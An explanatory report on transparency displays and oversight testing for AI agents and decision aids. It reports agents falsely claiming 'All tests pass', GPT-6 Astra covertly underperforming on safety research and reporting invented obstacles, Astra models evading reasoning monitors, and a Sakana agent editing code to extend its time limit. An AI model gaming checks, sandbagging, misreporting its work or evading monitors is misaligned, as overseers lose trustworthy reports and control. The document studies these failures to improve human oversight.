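Participants found the list of assumptions useful because it showed them choices they might have made differently. In the first study, several participants had changed their goals after seeing partial results, and some wanted to see more clearly how a new plan differed from the old one. A list of requirements would have to change when the goal does. If someone who asked for the cheapest ticket now wants a refundable one, a tick beside "cheapest ticket found" no longer means that the agent has finished.

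### Finding facts in a trace faster

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had more favourable results with a different kind of test in *AgentGUI*. Their software shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Users can open a desk to see that agent's run as an activity feed, a timeline, a terminal or a technical log, with previews of the files the agent has made.

Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one trace in AgentGUI and about another in the agent's standard dashboard. The questions covered things like how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced.

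| | Standard dashboard | AgentGUI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds | 0.023 |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% | 0.031 |

Average times were shorter with AgentGUI for all five types of question, and participants also reported less effort, frustration and mental demand. The researchers varied the order of the interfaces and used two traces for each task, so practice or one unusual trace is unlikely to explain the results.

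Still, the experiment had only eight participants, and Zhao and colleagues call the group rather homogeneous. One low score of 50% with the standard dashboard contributed to the difference in accuracy. The experiment is reasonable evidence that AgentGUI makes information easier to find than this one dashboard does, but weak evidence of how much other people would benefit.

The study also did not test whether people could tell good work from bad. The questions had definite answers in the trace, and participants were told where to look. The result is therefore compatible with the third Magentic-UI study, in which people found errors faster but missed just as many.

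*From Watching to Steering* (2026) comes closer to testing error detection. It compared a graphic called VibeTrace with the ordinary log of a coding agent, using ten traces from real sessions and one multiple-choice question about each. Some questions asked where an error was or what had caused it, and people answered faster and more accurately with the graphic. But participants who were asked where an error occurred could tell that there was one, which an operator would not know.

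### How biologists check their agents

In a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers give agents ordinary scientific tasks and judge whether the agents do them in an acceptable way. Passi and Singh use the researchers' work to illustrate three practices: auditing finished work, monitoring work in progress, and steering an agent before it starts.

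A task about fruit flies shows why it is useful to audit an agent's method as well as its answer. The agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the result.

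The monitoring example comes from another task, which was to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher made a simple graph of the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. If the two curves rise and fall together, something went wrong before the agent started labelling steps.

The alternating curves, like the slope between two bars, let an expert check a relation without reading numbers, but they cannot reveal every mistake. For example, some programming languages count from 0 and others from 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The graph would still look plausible, so an expert would need a different check to catch the error, such as comparing a few labels with the video.

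For steering, the team debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Short instructions let the agent choose a method, but it did slightly worse with them in one small experiment. Detailed instructions cost more to run, and one supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would only have to assemble it.

These cases come from a single laboratory, so they do not show how often such errors occur. The checks depend heavily on expertise that the designer of a general-purpose agent would not have, such as knowing that a fly's front legs alternate. A display could let experts add their own graphs and keep them visible while the agent works. Passi and Singh similarly recommend choosing what to show for each field, task and user rather than exposing everything.

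### What the agent's final report leaves out

Many operators read only the message the agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with logs that the surrounding software recorded automatically. On average, a message referred to 9% of the agent's actions.

A short report has to leave out most of an agent's actions, and a developer does not need to know every file it opened. Unsupported claims about results are a bigger problem than these omissions. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only searches through the test files. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no such action.

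The researchers checked 99 statements by hand and found support in the log for 36. A language model checking the same statements judged 66 to be supported, which reveals a weakness in automatic checking. These figures don't estimate how often reports are wrong, because the researchers chose the statements to cover different verdicts from the model.

Reports also resembled the original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. Someone who reads the plan and the report may therefore find that they agree and conclude that all went well, even though the agent did something else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the plan, log and report together, and marking which planned steps have a matching action. Most of the sessions used one product, Claude Code, and all involved programming, so agents for other work may report differently.

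### How far to believe an agent's stated confidence

A language model can output its confidence as a number, but that number may be far from its accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, gave an average confidence of 87% but was right 35% of the time. Training to improve its calibration lowered its average confidence to 40% and left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 36%. Newer and larger models may be better calibrated before such training.

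Models more often express doubt in words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, such as 50% for "toss-up" and 99% for "definite". They used these values to convert the wording of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into numbers. The numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance.

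The models also tended to write "possible" when they were more certain than a person using the word would be. Duan and colleagues therefore fitted new values to each model's phrases, based on how often its answers were right when it used them. A display could use such values to translate "probably" into a calibrated percentage.

The translation of a model's uncertainty phrases into numbers might not hold for a different kind of task. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They had each model answer the same question several times, measured how consistent the answers were, and calculated the average consistency for each phrase. For GPT-5, these averages were off by 0.11 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on new questions of the same kind, but by 0.26 on other kinds. For Gemini 3.1 Pro,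 the errors were 0.08 and 0.12.

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency does not show that an answer is accurate. But if even the link between a word such as "likely" and the model's consistency varies, a designer cannot assume that the word means the same in a legal summary as in a medical one.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that readers do not reliably correct for a language model's overconfident wording. The paper also cites research that traces this wording partly to training on people's preferences, since people prefer answers that sound certain.

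An agent can be reliable at each step of a long task and still often get the task wrong. Suppose it has a 99% chance of getting each of 50 steps right, the steps are independent, and any mistake spoils the result. The chance that the whole task is right is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A display with "99%" beside every step would look reassuring, although the agent would fail at about four tasks in ten. The operator needs a figure for the whole task, based on how often the agent has completed similar tasks correctly.

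### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

Even an operator who reads the entire trace sees only the reasoning that the model wrote down. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* described a case in which the written reasoning left out something important (quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions on some safety research and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse work.

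OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The tasks in each pair had the same technical content and differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which presented one as safety research and the other as capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

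OpenAI then removed sessions step by step to find out how much of the gap the written reasoning could account for.

| Sessions counted | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without a written decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any written ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A display that searched the reasoning for decisions to withhold help would have caught very little of the shortfall. Highlighting ethical doubts would have caught much more but produced many more alerts. In OpenAI employees' everyday use, such doubts appeared in 7.9% of the model's reasoning on safety tasks, while a written decision to withhold help without telling the user appeared in 0.25% of requests. Some of those doubts probably preceded good work, but the figures do not show how many.

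Sometimes the reasoning contained information that the operator needed but the final summary left out. In one case, a researcher asked GPT-6 Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. It omitted the grading model's reasoning, and its own reasoning included a decision not to mention the omission in the summary.

OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research. The company considers excessive caution the simplest explanation but has not found the exact cause. For a display, the motive matters less than the fact that the work looked like an honest attempt at a hard task.

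The problem persists in newer models. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI also reported in a September 2026 system card that Astra models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so.

### Evidence the agent did not write

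A display can show other evidence beside the agent's account. In a hypothetical example, a shipping company asks an agent to fix the software that predicts arrival times.

| Statement in the agent's report | Evidence beside it | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| "I fixed the tide calculation" | List of changed files | The agent also changed a file of tests |
| "All tests pass" | Record of test runs | The last run was before the final change |
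| "The port allows arrivals at night" | Passage from the port's rules | The rule covers only ships under 100 metres |

None of this requires the operator to read the trace. The software that runs the agent can record file changes and test runs automatically, and the display should quote the passage directly from the port's document rather than use the agent's paraphrase. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any statement about a result if the log contains no action that checked it. That would have flagged "All tests pass" in the session where no test ran. In the failed pizza order, a picture of the cart beside the log would have made the missing item easier to notice.

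Software can also do some of the comparison. AgentGUI includes a second language model that turns the task into a list of criteria and checks the agent's files against them. Zhao and colleagues tried this on agents that had to produce 15 files from a simulated patient's records. After one check and a chance to continue, a small model's completion rate rose from 44% to 78%, and a larger one's from 92% to 98%. The completion rate measured only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right. Judging contents is harder, and the model in the study of final reports was lenient, which is a reason not to display a second model's assessment as a green tick.

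Evidence is independent only if the agent cannot alter it. Passi and Singh recall that in 2024 Sakana AI tested an agent that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When experiments took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. An agent that can edit its own tests could likewise make a failing test pass, so the final test run should use a copy of the tests that the agent cannot change.

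None of this would have revealed the problem with the fruit-fly result, because the number was acceptable and only the method was wrong. When the method matters, the display has to show an intermediate result that depends on the method. A table with one row per fly would have revealed the shortcut at once, because the same values would have appeared over and over.

Covert underperformance is harder to catch, because test results and changed files can show that work is unfinished but not whether the agent could have finished it. One of OpenAI's researchers made no progress for days on a project with GPT-6 Astra, then moved ahead quickly after switching to another model. When an agent reports that it is blocked, a display could offer to run the same step with a different model and show both results side by side. If the second model succeeds, the operator knows the task itself was not the obstacle.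 If both fail, the task may be too hard, or both models may be underperforming for the same reason.

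## How should a transparency display be tested before it is used?

A display can look helpful and still mislead people, as the green ticks in the Magentic-UI study may have done, so a design team has to watch people use the display while the AI system is failing. Trust ratings, usability ratings and the average share of correct decisions are easier to collect, but all three can improve while people miss the most dangerous errors.

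Suppose a collision-avoidance system gives 1,000 recommendations, 10 of which would cause a collision. Without a transparency display, officers accept 940 of the 990 sound recommendations and reject 6 of the 10 dangerous ones, so they are right 94.6% of the time. With the display, they accept 980 of the sound ones but reject only 2 of the dangerous ones. Their accuracy rises to 98.2%, but the number of dangerous recommendations they accept doubles from 4 to 8. They would probably also rate the display highly, because it makes their work easier in nearly every case.

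People can also misjudge how much a tool has helped them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

### What each measure misses

Researchers can measure situation awareness with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as "Which vessels is the system tracking?" They check the answers against the simulator's data, so the score does not depend on people's opinion of their own awareness. But the score covers only what the researchers thought to ask about, and a question about tracked vessels may prompt the officer to check them when the screens come back. Someone can also answer correctly and still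 decide badly, as may have happened in the Delft experiment.

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A low rating can mean either that the display saved work or that the operator stopped checking. The ratings can also miss real effects. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which people worked as reactor operators in a simulator. Measurements of brain and heart activity picked up effects of automation and task type that the ratings did not always show.

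Eye tracking can show whether an officer looked at the fishing boat that had no ring around it, but not whether the officer understood what they saw. Looking at a task less often also doesn't always harm performance, since the Army aviators looked at two of their tasks less often without doing significantly worse on them.

Reliance behaviour, meaning which advice people accept and reject, is the closest measure of what the designer wants to know. Every test should report the hit rate and correct rejection rate, with d′ and c as a supplement. These measures do not show why someone accepted a recommendation, and they count a wasteful detour and a collision as one error each, so a team should report the dangerous errors separately.

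In an emergency, the operator also has to act in time. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a 2022 study protocol, includes measures of how long people take to recognise a problem and how long they take to act. Averages of these times can mislead because they leave out people who never notice the problem. If nine of ten ship's officers notice a failure with display A, after 20 seconds on average, and five of ten notice it with display B, after 12 seconds on average, display B looks faster but is probably worse. A more useful figure is the share of all officers who bring the ship to safety before the deadline.

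A 2026 review, *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, adds that evaluations should check whether people keep their own skills. For the ship, that would mean switching the system off after several weeks of use and comparing how the officers perform with how they performed before they had it.

### Joint Activity Testing

Joint Activity Testing measures the person and the AI as one team, whereas engineers often test the AI alone and then ask separately whether people like its display. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes how researchers at Ohio State University measure the team's performance as the work becomes more challenging. The test has to include some cases where the AI is strong, some where it is mediocre and some where it is wrong.

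Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* plots performance against difficulty. In an invented example, officers with display A make good decisions on 90% of easy cases, 80% of moderate ones and 70% of hard ones. With display B, the figures are 100%, 95% and 45%. Both displays average 80%, but the graph shows that performance with display B falls sharply on hard cases. The paper presents the method as a way to find this kind of brittleness, including in rare cases that nobody tested.

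That last use needs caution. A steady decline gives some basis for estimating how the team would do on slightly harder cases, but a graph can't show a sudden failure caused by something that none of the test cases included, such as a regatta.

### The nurse study

Morey, Rayo and David Woods used the method in a study of 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants.

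Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Better judgement meant higher concern for emergency patients and lower concern for the others. Every case came with a chart of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. The researchers compared four conditions:

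- the chart with no AI help
- the chart with an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- the chart with AI annotations highlighting the data relevant to the patient's condition
- the chart with both the prediction and the annotations

Compared with working without AI, participants did 53–67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations without predictions also helped in some cases and harmed in others, but their effect was weaker.

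These percentages are not changes in the number of correct answers. The caption of the results graph in AI Frontiers describes them as the change in concern relative to how well participants distinguished emergency from non-emergency patients without AI. The natural reading is

impact = change in concern in the right direction / gap in concern without AI

where the gap is the average concern for emergency patients minus the average for the others. Suppose that without AI the averages are 7 and 4, a gap of 3 points. If a misleading prediction lowers concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 4, the impact is −3/3, or −100%. The nurse is now no more worried about this patient than about a typical patient who is not in danger. At −120%, concern falls to 3.4, so the emergency patient seems safer than the typical non-emergency one.

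The same figures show how an average could hide the harm. The midpoints of the two ranges are a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If nine in ten cases resembled the best ones and one in ten the worst, the average impact would be (0.9 × 60) − (0.1 × 108), or about +43%. A hospital that looked only at this average would conclude the tool was a great success.

The annotations should have helped nurses catch the bad predictions, since the highlighted data sometimes did not support them. Rayo's explanation is that the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. If so, making the prediction less prominent might give the annotations more influence, but a team would have to test that separately.

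The AI also did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily by themselves, and when its prediction was misleading, the nurses got these cases wrong too. The researchers' further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was right. The researchers do not think the participants were careless or had deliberately left the decision to the AI.

The large number of participants makes it unlikely that a few unusual people produced the results, but ten patients is still a small sample. Only 12 participants were licensed nurses, although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience. Rating concern is also easier than deciding which bed to go to first on a busy ward. The study is strong evidence that a bad prediction can seriously distort judgement, but it does not show how often this happens in hospitals.

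### A test plan

A team can begin by running the system on live data without letting anyone act on its output, and comparing the output with what happened. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) calls this silent deployment and recommends it for assessing how a system performs locally and for different groups of patients. Silent deployment also provides real errors to use as test cases. The team can then add serious failures too rare to have occurred yet.

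For the collision-avoidance display, the cases might be these.

| How the AI performs | Situation | What the officer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Open water, every vessel tracked | Accept the turn quickly |
| Mediocre | Heavy rain, and the recommended turn is safe but much too wide | Check it and make a smaller turn |
| Wrong, and the display contains a clue | A fishing boat has no ring around it | Notice the missing ring and reject the turn |
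| Wrong, and the display looks normal | A ferry's ring is in the wrong place because its transponder is faulty | Notice the mismatch with the radar and reject the turn |

The team is most likely to leave out the last row, because the display has nothing to contribute there. But the team needs that row to find out whether a clear, tidy chart makes officers less likely to look at the radar. The team should report the results for each row separately.

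Comparing three groups of officers makes the results interpretable. One group works without the AI, one has the AI's recommendations but no transparency display, and one has both. If officers with the display miss more failures than those with only the recommendations, the display is doing harm. If both groups with the AI miss more than the group without it, the recommendations are part of the problem, and a better display may not be enough.

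All three groups should also answer the radio, keep a lookout and do the rest of the job, at the busiest level officers normally face. The team should score this other work too, because an officer could catch every bad recommendation by neglecting it.

Failures in the test should be rare, since people who see one every few minutes will expect the next. But rare failures produce little data. One solution is to test many officers and give each one a long run of good advice with a single dangerous error near the end. If 20 officers all catch the error, the true share who would miss it could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 officers, that limit falls to about 5%. Comparing two displays takes more people. If the better display raises detection from 60% to 80%, the team needs about 80 officers per display for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

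Few companies could recruit that many ship's officers. A smaller team could instead show each officer several failures in a separate session. The results will probably be too favourable because the officers will be expecting failures, but the sessions can still reveal which failures people never notice.

The officers should have the same training as future users and enough practice for their performance to level off, but they should not have seen the failures used in the test beforehand. They should also vary in experience. AI Frontiers reports that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes, so it would not be safe to test only senior captains.

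The team should write down what counts as a pass before the test starts. It might require that at least 90% of officers avoid the collision in each dangerous case, and that this percentage is never lower with the display than without it. The team cannot measure everything. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical decision aids, suggests deciding openly what to measure and recording the rest as assumptions.

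If the officers miss a failure, it is worth fixing the software so that the failure cannot recur. The team then needs new failures for the next test, because the old one can no longer test whether officers can cope with a surprise. The developers of Joint Activity Testing acknowledge that this process is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's main requirement is in the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *Article 14* covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their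 tendency to rely on the system too much.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates do not depend on when technical standards are ready. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Aviation has its own rules, and the regulators who write them only have to take the AI Act's requirements into account.

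Article 14 does not require providers to test whether operators notice failures, nor does it set a share of failures that operators must catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways an auditor could check compliance. The auditor could use a checklist, which might cover whether the operator has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Alternatively, the auditor could run an experiment in which operators monitor the system for a set time, and measure whether they detect its errors and override them.

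A hospital could meet every item on such a checklist for the tool in the nurse study. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak test, because the warnings in Vicente and Matute's experiments did not reliably reduce errors. However, experiments need specialist staff, their results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

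A draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), may make the requirement more specific. It was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. The European Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Article 14.

Nuclear regulators have asked for tests with operators for much longer. NRC staff use *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) to review the human-factors work of companies that want to build or run nuclear plants. One step is integrated system validation, in which crews work through scenarios in a simulator to show whether the people, software and equipment together meet the plant's performance requirements. The scenarios include failures of instruments and displays. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out a method and review criteria for this step.

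Nuclear reviewers therefore look for evidence of how crews cope with failures, which Article 14 does not require. Their guidance is not legally binding, and it sets no detection rate that every control room must reach. It also predates today's AI systems, which can give wrong advice while every instrument is working. A company proposing an AI aid for a control room would need to add test scenarios in which this happens.
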